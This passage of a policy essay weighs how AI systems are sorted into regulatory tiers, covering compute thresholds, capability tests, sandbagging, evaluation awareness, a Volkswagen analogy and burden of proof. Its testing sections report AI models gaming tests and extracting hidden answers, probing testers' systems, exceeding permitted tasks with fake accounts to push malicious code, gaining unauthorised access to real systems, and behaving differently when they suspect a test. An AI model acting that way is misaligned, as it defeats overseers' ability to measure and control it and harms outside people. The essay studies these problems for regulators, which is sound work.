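A fixed threshold covers more models every year. A 10^25 FLOP training run that takes 5.6 million chip-hours would cost about $11 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost less than $4 million three years later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) predicted that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

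Some of these models will present little risk, and checking them will take time that regulators could spend on the most capable ones. Better training methods also mean that models below the threshold can have dangerous abilities, and the threshold will miss them. Raising it would reduce the time spent on low-risk models but would also exclude more models with dangerous abilities.

Raising the threshold would also change which developers could easily stay below it. Training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari's hardware study, so a threshold set at the largest model's compute would be 1/64 of the largest model's compute three years later. A leading developer can't get below such a low threshold without giving up most of its compute, but a smaller developer whose planned model is close to the threshold can do so fairly easily. If the EU raised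 the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend in work that Ansari cites, the developers who could easily stay below it would be those planning models near that level, which are much larger than models near the current threshold.

A threshold based on training cost adjusts automatically to some extent, because the same money buys more computation each year. This is partly why California's vetoed bill combined its cost threshold with a compute threshold. But cost is easier to manipulate when a developer's biggest investor also sells it cloud computing at a discount. Another option is to cover models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expected such a rule to cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year, but a developer would need to know how much compute its competitors had used to predict its own tier.

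The Commission can change the EU threshold and add other indicators without new legislation. Arnold and Bernardo recommend reviews on a predictable schedule and a clause that limits how far a regulator can extend the law. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to prepare to replace the measure itself, not just the number.

### The French 50-employee threshold

French labour law shows how firms behave around a sharp threshold. At 50 employees, a firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and later had to prepare a formal plan before large redundancies. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that far more firms reported 49 employees than 50, and estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In the paper's main model, the overall welfare loss was 3.4% of GDP, but it fell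 to 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

Some of these firms avoided growing, but other research suggests that many were larger than they reported. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), writing for France's statistics office, found that the drop at 50 employees was much sharper in firms' own tax declarations than in records based on individual employees. They estimated that removing the thresholds at 10, 20 and 50 employees would reduce the share of firms with fewer than 10 by only about 0.4 percentage points. Askenazy, Breda, Moreau and Pecheu (2022) also concluded that under-reporting explained much of the cluster at 49.

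AI developers might do both, but mainly if their models would otherwise be slightly above the threshold. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), whose work the Commission cites for its compute formula, found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. By that rule, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP increases the error by about 1%, while cutting it from 10^26 to 10^25 increases the error by about 12%. Later research has revised the details, but this difference explains why a small developer might accept the cut and a leading one wouldn't. Similarly, the French rules gave a car manufacturer with thousands of workers little reason to shrink below 50.

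The comparison has limits. French researchers could study hundreds of thousands of firms, whereas Epoch AI had identified only a little over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. With so few models, a handful just below the threshold could be a coincidence, and many developers no longer publish their compute. The researchers could also check what firms declared against independent employee records. The EU has no such records for compute, so if it noticed a cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, it couldn't easily tell whether developers had used less compute or underreported it.

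### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to regulate large developers instead of particular models. In their example, the law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They also consider a trigger based only on compute spending.

A trigger based on a company's annual spending avoids several of the problems with compute. A company that spends $5 billion a year is covered whether it trains one huge model, distils ten small ones, or spends the money on longer reasoning. Nobody has to decide when a modified model counts as new. The company could instead report regularly on new capabilities in any of its models, including those it hasn't released. The law could also deal with risks that no single model creates, such as an employee stealing a valuable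 training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators can follow changes in companies more easily than changes in technology.

A company could still try to stay below the threshold by dividing a $1.2 billion budget between three subsidiaries, each spending $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies train leading models that an artificial split would be obvious. This is convincing for subsidiaries, but it is less clear what should happen when an independent partner pays for the data centre, or when a company records research as product development. Their definition of covered research also depends partly on the research's "express or foreseeable aim", so a company has some control over the evidence, as it does with intended purpose under the AI Act.

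A more serious objection is that small companies may build dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and they have no good answer for how to regulate everyone else. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds to developer-level ones for now, combined with other measures. They think the special risks come from the models, while the companies that make them vary a lot. A spending threshold would also impose the heavier duties on a company that spends heavily on harmless AI and exempt a small team with an efficient method.

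Under the proposal, someone still has to decide which of a covered company's models need the strictest safeguards, and the company will usually know the most about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a mixed version in which training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP brings the whole developer under the law. A covered developer then couldn't escape the law by releasing only small distilled models, but a developer that never trained a large model would remain exempt, however capable its small models were.

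## Can tests of what a system does replace the developer's word?

Tests can show that a developer has put its model in too low a tier, but not that a low tier is correct. A model that takes over a simulated company network in a test clearly has that ability. A model that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or unclear instructions. It is therefore much safer for a regulator to use tests to move a model up a tier than to excuse its developer from heavier duties.

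### From a score to a tier

To turn a test into a legal trigger, a regulator would choose a task that represents a danger and set a pass mark. Testers would then try to get the model's best performance on the task, which is called elicitation, and the regulator would apply the rule to the result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has built a task called "The Last Ones" that could serve this purpose. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same task. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts and reached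 step 17 on average (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

If the pass mark were a single success, both models would go into the higher tier. If it were five successes in ten attempts, neither would. If it were an average of 20 steps, only Mythos Preview would. The best pass mark depends on the danger. An attacker who can retry easily needs only one success, which is a reason for a low pass mark. But failed attempts can alert a real company's defenders, whereas the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

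The number of attempts and the tools matter as much as the pass mark. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time with basic tools and 10% of the time with better ones. Testers then let it use four times as many tokens on each attempt. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raises success on its cyber tasks by roughly the same amount. If each doubling adds 10 percentage points here, the model now succeeds 30% of the time. Its chance of reaching the higher tier varies enormously:

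| Test conditions | Success per attempt | Rule: one success in 10 | Rule: one success in 50 | Rule: five successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic tools | 2% | 18% | 64% | Almost 0% |
| Better tools | 10% | 65% | 99% | 0.2% |
| Better tools, four times the tokens | 30% | 97% | Almost 100% | 15% |

The model is the same in every row. If its developer ran ten attempts with basic tools under the one-success rule, the model would have an 82% chance of staying in the lower tier, and the developer could report the result truthfully.

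A test's token limit can determine its result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that standard tests cap the compute a model can use, and that raising the cap changes the model's measured ability. According to The Decoder, no model that AISI tested could complete "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens. A rule that allowed only 20 million would have put all of them in the lower tier. But a regulator can't just remove the limit, because steady gains on hard tasks require exponentially more tokens, which makes accurate testing increasingly expensive.

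Scores near a pass mark are unreliable even when no one tries to influence them. In July 2026, CAISI scored the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. Two weeks later, a joint assessment by CAISI and AISI scored it at 24%. If the pass mark had been 23%, the model would have changed tier between the two reports.

### What a failure proves

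Ten failures in ten attempts are not conclusive, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten in about one of every 20 such tests. The result also applies only to the tools and instructions that the testers used. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a short prompt from its developer that only told it how to lay out its answer.

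Refusals can also look like inability. CAISI therefore tested the capabilities of American models with their outer safeguards switched off, although it left in place any refusals trained into the models. The difference between refusal and inability matters for a tier based on ability, such as the EU's top tier for models, where safeguards don't count.

A rule that rewards low scores gives the developer a reason to test badly. The developer can spend less on elicitation, stop early or choose tasks that don't suit the model. Deliberately producing a score below a model's true ability is called sandbagging, and an outsider may be unable to tell it from the effect of a small testing budget. The developer is also usually best at getting good results from its own model, so the rule would discourage the most skilled tester from testing thoroughly.

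One remedy is to let a genuine success by any competent tester move the model up a risk tier, but to count failures in the developer's favour only if the testers met a minimum standard for attempts, tools and token budgets. No such standard is generally accepted yet, though AISI has published a checklist of good practice and called for shared norms on elicitation.

Successes need checking too, because models sometimes cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of the software tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long people need to do them. The model often exploited flaws in the tests, and once extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.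 If the law set a threshold of 40 hours, the model's tier would depend on how the regulator treated cheating.

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical tier for AI self-improvement, based partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. This independent check on the developer therefore still relied partly on the developer's word.

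Cheating can reveal an ability. AISI once set a model a cyber task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. A regulator who saw only the failing score would have missed the most important result.

Tests also cover only the dangers somebody thought to test for. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a global mechanism for pausing AI development, rejects capability tests as the main trigger. It would instead use broad tests to adjust a compute threshold when models reach the same performance with less compute. Developers would then have less incentive to score low, because their results wouldn't directly decide their own tiers.

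### What outside testers found

Government testers have found that developers' published scores can make models look better than they are. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in 2025, according to NIST. In April 2026 it tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models that were about two months old, but CAISI found it closer to one that was eight months old.

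The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 scored 97% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 92%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on a science test, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference.

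CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows a similar gap. The developer, Z.ai, described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai published no benchmark results for cyberattacks. CAISI tested that ability itself and judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest at cyberattacks of the models whose weights anyone can download. A regulator that relied on Z.ai's tests would have had no score for one of the dangers most likely to determine a model's tier.

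These developers had commercial reasons to make their models look strong, and the discrepancies made them look stronger. The discrepancies aren't evidence that developers already understate their models' capabilities to escape regulation. But a company that can make a model look better by choosing benchmarks can also make it look worse. CAISI has its own interest in the results. When it published the 2025 comparison, the US Commerce Secretary used it to declare that American AI "dominates". PortBench is also secret, so outsiders can't check it.

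Testers' access to models and companies varied widely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that most outsiders still test a model through an API, which lets them send it requests, and don't see the developer's internal systems. It also describes the first two times evaluators worked inside a frontier developer, with access closer to an employee's.

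| Subject | Access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI ran the published weights on its own servers | Works only for models with published weights |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI ran selected cyber tests | The overall cyber estimate depends on one benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR used an API to test the final model and a version without the usual guardrails | OpenAI could block conclusions based on confidential information |
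| Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents | One METR employee spent three weeks testing it | Covered only some of the monitoring systems |
| OpenAI's agents after they hacked Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research investigated on site for six days | Investigators couldn't query the model involved |

METR says that OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with employee-like access. That would help evaluators investigate how a company uses its models internally, which they can't determine through API tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

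Test results also need to have consequences. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings (86%) that met its criteria for significant risk, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, so the share they ignored could be lower. If the law tied developers' duties to test results, a dangerous result would change those duties whether or not the developer chose to respond.

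The US government has yet to show how its own tests would work. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it hadn't disclosed the metrics or a start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

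### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may also lower its own score or behave better than usual. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Such evaluations examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, especially when it has an opportunity to do harm.

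The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model was certain, or that it behaved differently as a result. It is even weaker evidence that capability scores are too low. Most capability tests look like tests, and a model that recognises one can still do its best, so a score would be too low only if the model also held back. But a model has to recognise tests to hold back only in them, and Mythos 5.2 apparently suspects them very readily. Testers therefore can't rule out that it held back by assuming it wouldn't notice the test.

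Anthropic's own measure more directly addresses whether awareness affects behaviour. Its tools for reading a model's internal state linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a regulator wouldn't know whether to adjust a score up, down or not at all.

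One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. It also measured honesty rather than skill, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 hides its abilities.

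In a 2026 AISI cyber evaluation with internet access, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of being tested.

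Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. In replications, it frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise testers in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion might explain the good behaviour.

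The correct tier depends little on whether the developer or the model caused a low score, but the cause matters for punishment because a developer may not know that its model performed below its ability.

### Volkswagen on the road

Car regulators have dealt with a product that behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the pollution controls properly only during them. The cars passed the official test but emitted far more nitrogen oxides in ordinary driving.

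In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had passed in a California government laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so at least one diesel could usually meet it on the road.

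Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested them again and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception. The road measurements showed that something was wrong, but getting an explanation required a regulator with the power to keep new models off the market.

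The EU had already been preparing road tests, and made them part of the approval of new car models from September 2017. At first, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. From 2020 the EU lowered the road limit for new models to 1.43 times the laboratory limit, or about 114 milligrams. The US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests without revealing in advance what they were. The road tests and the undisclosed tests made it less useful to design a car for one known test.

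The researchers had three advantages that AI testers often lack. They could obtain the cars without Volkswagen's permission, measure the same gas on the road and in the laboratory, and expect the problem to appear on almost any drive. CAISI can obtain models without the developer's permission when their weights are public. Outsiders can buy access to a closed model, but its safeguards may block the dangerous tasks that a tier test requires. Testers also have no standard unit for comparing a model's skill at cyberattacks in a simulation with its skill on a real network. And a model that could help an attacker may show no sign of it in millions of ordinary conversations.

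### Evidence from use after release

The closest AI equivalent to a road test is a record of how people use a system after its release. Such records suit the EU's high-risk list particularly well, because a system's place on that list depends on its use. Suppose a provider calls its CV software "preparatory", but recruiters open the files of almost everyone in the top tenth of its ranking and hardly anyone below. Customers' logs would show that the software determined who got considered, without any test of the underlying model. Labour courts use rosters and messages in much the same way.

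Records of use can prove that a model has a dangerous ability if an incident occurs, but a clean record doesn't prove that the model lacks one. If a million uses pass without a harmful case, the true rate could still be about three in a million, even if somebody would have noticed every case. That estimate also depends on future users resembling past ones. If none of the million uses involved an attempt to attack a network, the records provide almost no evidence of what an attacker could do.

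The developer usually holds the records and may miss things in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real third-party systems. The search missed a fourth case, which Anthropic discovered after gathering more transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. All four cases came from cybersecurity tests that had accidentally been connected to the internet. Customer records would be harder to search, because they raise privacy problems and users may hide what they are doing.

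The EU's reporting rules are also likely to miss misclassified products. Providers of high-risk systems and systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, and providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. A provider that has wrongly put its product in a lower tier will normally assume that these duties don't apply, so the authority receives the least information about the products whose classification most needs checking. A basic duty to report serious incidents in every tier would reduce this problem and add little work for providers whose products cause none.

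Reports from outsiders can also help. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that policymakers focus too much on pre-release tests by the developer or its contractors. Independent researchers are more numerous, have no contract with the company and can respond quickly to new problems. They can't see private logs, but a flaw that several of them reproduce is strong evidence, whatever the developer's own tests found.

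Testers also need to retest systems after updates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could be due to chance, but the later version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had solved before. According to the UK government, AISI now tests leading systems before and after release.

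A regulator could adapt the EU's limit on the gap between a car's laboratory and road emissions. If a model scored higher in a later independent test than the developer had reported, by more than a set margin, the developer would have to explain the difference and classify the model again. The margin would need to allow for better tools and larger token budgets, which can raise the score of an unchanged model. A developer that had tested carefully would usually have an explanation and the records to support it.

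## Should the law presume the higher tier unless the developer proves otherwise?

The law should presume the higher tier where classifying a system too low could do far more harm than classifying it too high. There is less reason to do so for ordinary office software. A presumption also achieves little if developers can decide for themselves whether they have rebutted it. The EU AI Act allows this for products on its high-risk list, whose providers can write their own rebuttal and start selling. The developer of a model above the compute threshold, however, keeps the heavier duties until the European Commission accepts its arguments.

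### The argument and its premises

The case for putting the burden of proof on developers runs as follows:

1. The developer holds most of the evidence about its system.
2. The developer gains if the system ends up in a low tier.
3. The developer can produce proof of the correct tier more cheaply than anyone else.
4. A party in that position should have to prove its case.
5. Therefore, the developer should have to prove that its system belongs in the lower tier.

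The claim that the developer holds the evidence is strongest for training records, compute figures and models that never leave the company. It is weaker once a product is on sale. An employer that uses hiring software, for example, knows better than the software company whether its recruiters follow the software's ranking. The claim is weaker still for models with published weights, which anyone can test. Sometimes the developer has no evidence either, because it never ran the tests. A duty to disclose wouldn't help then, but a burden of proof would give the developer a reason to run the tests. EU chemicals law takes this approach, under the slogan "no data, no market". A company that makes a tonne or more of a substance a year generally can't sell it without registering safety data.

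Developers usually gain from a low tier, but this alone can't settle who should bear the burden of proof, because both sides of almost any dispute gain from winning it. The developer's interest matters here because the developer also chooses which tests to run and which results to keep. Shifting the burden doesn't fix that, since a developer that has to prove its case will look for favourable evidence. Someone independent still has to do the testing or check it.

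The claim about cost resembles an older idea in accident law, that responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, include it among seven factors for designing AI rules and warn that the factors often conflict. A developer already has the model, the logs and the engineers, but a regulator can build one test and use it on a hundred products, and a small company can't build a good bioweapons test at all. For the most capable models, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The cheapest arrangement may therefore be for the developer to pay and give access while the government tests.

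The fourth premise is weak because "prove its case" can mean two things. Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, the duty to supply evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The first three premises support a burden of production. An authority could demand the developer's records and test results but would still have to show that the system belongs in the higher tier. The argument needs another premise, about whether it is worse to place a system in too high a tier or too low a one, to justify ruling against the developer when the evidence is evenly balanced.

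### Which mistake costs more?

Let q be the probability that a system belongs in the higher tier. Let H be the harm that the heavier duties would prevent if it does, minus their cost, and let c be the cost of those duties if it doesn't. On average, the higher tier is the better choice when

q × H > (1 − q) × c,

or in other words when q is greater than c / (c + H).

The €400,000 below is the upper estimate of compliance costs from the deterrence model, and the other amounts are invented:

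| System | Cost if unnecessary (c) | Net harm prevented (H) | Choose the higher tier if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that files job applications | €400,000 | €100,000 | 80% |
| Software that ranks job applicants | €400,000 | €4 million | 9% |
| Model that could help attack networks | €20 million | €1 billion | 2% |

If an authority has little evidence and puts q at 10% for all of them, it should place the ranking software and the model in the higher tier and the filing software in the lower one. A presumption that covers all AI would therefore put the filing software in the wrong tier, while one limited to listed uses and abilities is much more likely to be right.

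H is hard to estimate, and a frightening demonstration can inflate the estimate. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) discusses an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemic pathogens. The answers alarmed many people, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If a model adds nothing to what an attacker can already look up, heavier duties on its developer prevent very little. That comparison used much weaker models than today's, and Anthropic has since tentatively placed one of its models above its lower weapons threshold, but the right baseline is still what people can do without the model.

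### An illustrative three-part test

The test below is a thought experiment on the pattern of the ABC test, and no legislature has adopted it. A system or model is in the higher tier unless its developer shows all of the following:

- **(a) Abilities:** outside testers, working to a set standard of effort, find that it lacks the dangerous abilities on a published list.
- **(b) Function:** neither the developer nor its customers sell or use it for a regulated function, such as hiring.
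- **(c) Origin:** it does not derive from a higher-tier system and is not part of one.

The developer sends its proof to an authority, and the heavier duties apply until the authority accepts it. As with the ABC test, failing even one condition is enough to keep those duties in place.

The origin condition needs a narrow reading from the start. A spam filter that runs on one of the most capable models is, in a sense, part of a higher-tier system, and so is almost every other product built on such a model. A product should therefore fail the condition only if it passes the larger system's dangerous abilities on to users or contributes to a regulated decision. A filter that only lets users sort mail would meet the condition.

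The 70-billion-parameter model that learned from a much larger one would go into the higher tier even though it stayed below the EU's compute threshold, because it fails the origin condition. This seems right if it learned to attack networks and excessive if it learned only to teach algebra. The law could exempt the algebra model if it passed an especially demanding set of tests. But then a strong result on one condition would make up for a weak one on another, which is how firms could work around the balancing test in Borello. The tier would also depend on tests that found no dangerous capability, which are weak evidence that the model has none.

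Under this test, the developer would need training records to show that a small model's origin was harmless, and missing records would count against the developer. The authority wouldn't have to discover the model's origin itself, which it might struggle to do.

A narrow module inside a hiring product is an easier case. Suppose it extracts schools, employers and dates from CVs and sends them to a second module that ranks the applicants. It has no dangerous abilities, but it fails the function condition because employers use it to hire, and the origin condition because it contributes to the ranking. The result is the same under the Commission's draft guidelines. Under the presumption, however, the company would have to show that the module was separate, whereas now an inspector has to find the connection.

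The test is less fair to an independent supplier that sells the same module to 50 customers and doesn't know what they connect it to. It would make more sense to judge that supplier by how it markets the module and what it knows, and to put the burden of proof on whoever assembles the hiring product.

The last example is a model that only the developer's own staff use, to write code and run experiments. It meets the function condition unless the law lists AI research as a regulated function or the company also uses the model to screen job applicants. It fails the origin condition if the company built it from an earlier higher-tier model. If the company trained it from scratch, the result depends on the model's abilities, and the company has to let outsiders test a model that the public may not know about.

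| Case | Abilities | Function | Origin | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model below the compute threshold | Unknown until tested | Depends on customers | Fails | Higher |
| CV module that feeds a ranking tool | Passes | Fails | Fails | Higher |
| Same module in a library catalogue | Passes | Passes | Passes | Lower |
| Internal model trained from scratch | Unknown until tested | Passes | Passes | Higher until testers clear it |

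If no authority knows that the internal model exists, it makes no practical difference which tier the law presumes.

### When is a bright line better?

Some of these conditions could be precise rules and others open standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of legal drafting, distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule means before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a judge decides what a standard means afterwards, as with a ban on driving at excessive speed. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more to use because people pay for advice about what it means and judges must interpret it in each case.

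Frequency is therefore central to Kaplow's analysis. If writing a precise rule costs R more than writing a standard, and the rule saves s each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper after n uses when

n × s > R.

Suppose studying hiring software and writing a detailed rule for it costs €3 million, and the rule saves €10,000 per product in legal advice and official time. The rule would pay for itself after 300 products. A market with thousands of hiring tools could reach that number quickly. But there are so few of the most advanced models that the technology might change, and lawmakers might have to rewrite a rule for them, before there were 300.

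By this reasoning, precise rules suit the many ordinary high-risk products, and case-by-case judgement suits the few most capable models. AI law has partly done the opposite. The EU set a numerical threshold for models, but the tier of a CV tool depends on how words such as "narrow" and "preparatory" are interpreted. The threshold is useful because a developer has to know before training whether it must notify anyone. A rebuttable presumption can keep that advantage by using a clear threshold to determine who must notify, then a closer review of any developer that seeks to leave the tier.

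Kaplow also separates precision from simplicity. Drafters can add as many exceptions to a rule as they are willing to write, so a rule need not cover harmless cases, though people often criticise rules for doing so. A compute threshold is over-inclusive because it uses one number. However, exceptions make the rule harder to write and understand, and a company can redesign its product to qualify for one. AB 5's exemptions grew as organised groups lobbied for them, and exceptions to a compute threshold could grow the same way.

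### Harmless products and small firms

A presumption makes developers pay to prove that harmless products belong in the lower tier. Suppose 1,000 products have listed uses, 100 of them belong in the higher tier, and developers would wrongly declare 40 of those 100 to be in the lower one. If proof costs €20,000 per product, developers of the 900 harmless products pay €18 million in total. Compliance for the 40 misclassified products costs up to €400,000 each, or at most another €16 million. At that maximum, the presumption is worth its cost only if it prevents more than €850,000 of harm per misclassified product, assuming it catches all 40. This is plausible but far from certain for software that decides who gets a job or a loan, and very unlikely for minor office tools.

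The burden also falls more heavily on small companies. A proof that costs €20,000 is trivial for a large company but adds 40% to the cost of a product that took €50,000 to develop. Guha and colleagues say licensing might entrench established companies, and describe audits as effective but expensive. A small firm could avoid some of this cost if the developer of the underlying model has already paid to test it for dangerous abilities. The firm could then rely on those results and prove only what its own product is for.

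Exempting small firms altogether would be riskier. Guha and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery model on an in-house server took less than six hours to generate 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold for toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. The model wasn't a large language model, and a threshold based on company size or compute would probably have missed it.

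### Proving an absence and waiting for an answer

Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove an ability doesn't exist. The law would have to ask for less, such as evidence that the success rate is below a stated level under stated conditions. If a model fails every one of n independent attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/n. They need about 60 failures to rule out a rate of 5%, and about 300 to rule out 1%. At $200 an attempt, 300 attempts at each of 20 tasks would cost $1.2 million, which a frontier developer can afford but a start-up probably can't.

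Such a result can become outdated, so any exemption that depends on it should expire after a fixed period or when testers get much better tools. Other industries also accept limited proof. A drug company shows that its trials were large enough and found few enough problems, without having to show that the medicine is harmless to everyone.

Delay may be a bigger practical problem than proof. Suppose an authority can review 50 files a month and receives 80. After a year its backlog is 360 files, more than seven months of work, and the developers waiting don't know which duties will apply to their finished products. The law could treat silence as acceptance, but if the authority is understaffed, developers would in effect be classifying themselves again. If silence counts as refusal, harmless products stay in the higher tier while they wait for review. A compromise would let the product launch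 in the lower tier after, say, 90 days, and hold the developer liable for all the skipped duties if the authority later rejected its proof. That works for a CV tool but not for a model whose weights anyone can copy within hours of release.

### Where the labour analogy fails

A courier knows who sets the prices and the hours, and can take the company to court. A person harmed by an AI system, such as a rejected job applicant, often knows too little about it to challenge the developer's label, and nobody can sue over a cyberattack before it happens. A presumption that applied only after a challenge would therefore achieve little for AI. It would have to take effect when the developer does something it can't avoid, such as releasing a product or starting a large training run.

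Employment is also easier to observe than a model's abilities. Rosters and payments show how a driver has worked, while a model may have abilities that even its developer hasn't found. Its tier also depends partly on what it could do for somebody else with better tools, whereas a driver's status depends on what has already happened. This added uncertainty makes a presumption more useful, but it also makes it much harder for the developer to prove that a lower tier applies.

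The case for copying the ABC test is weaker at the frontier because there are so few developers. No state can inspect every firm that hires a contractor, so California has good reason to use a simple test that firms can apply themselves. But a government can identify every frontier developer and test its models directly. Hiring and credit software looks much more like the labour market, since it has many providers and regulators can't realistically examine each product.

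Harms also differ in how well money can repair them. FedEx paid its California drivers about ten years after they sued, but the money could still replace most of what they had lost. No payment would undo a pathogen's release. Hiring software falls somewhere in between. If 800 people applied for one job, a court couldn't easily tell who would have been hired without the software, so even a willing company wouldn't know whom to compensate. H is larger when a payment can repair less of the harm, which strengthens the case for settling the tier before release.

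### Approval before release

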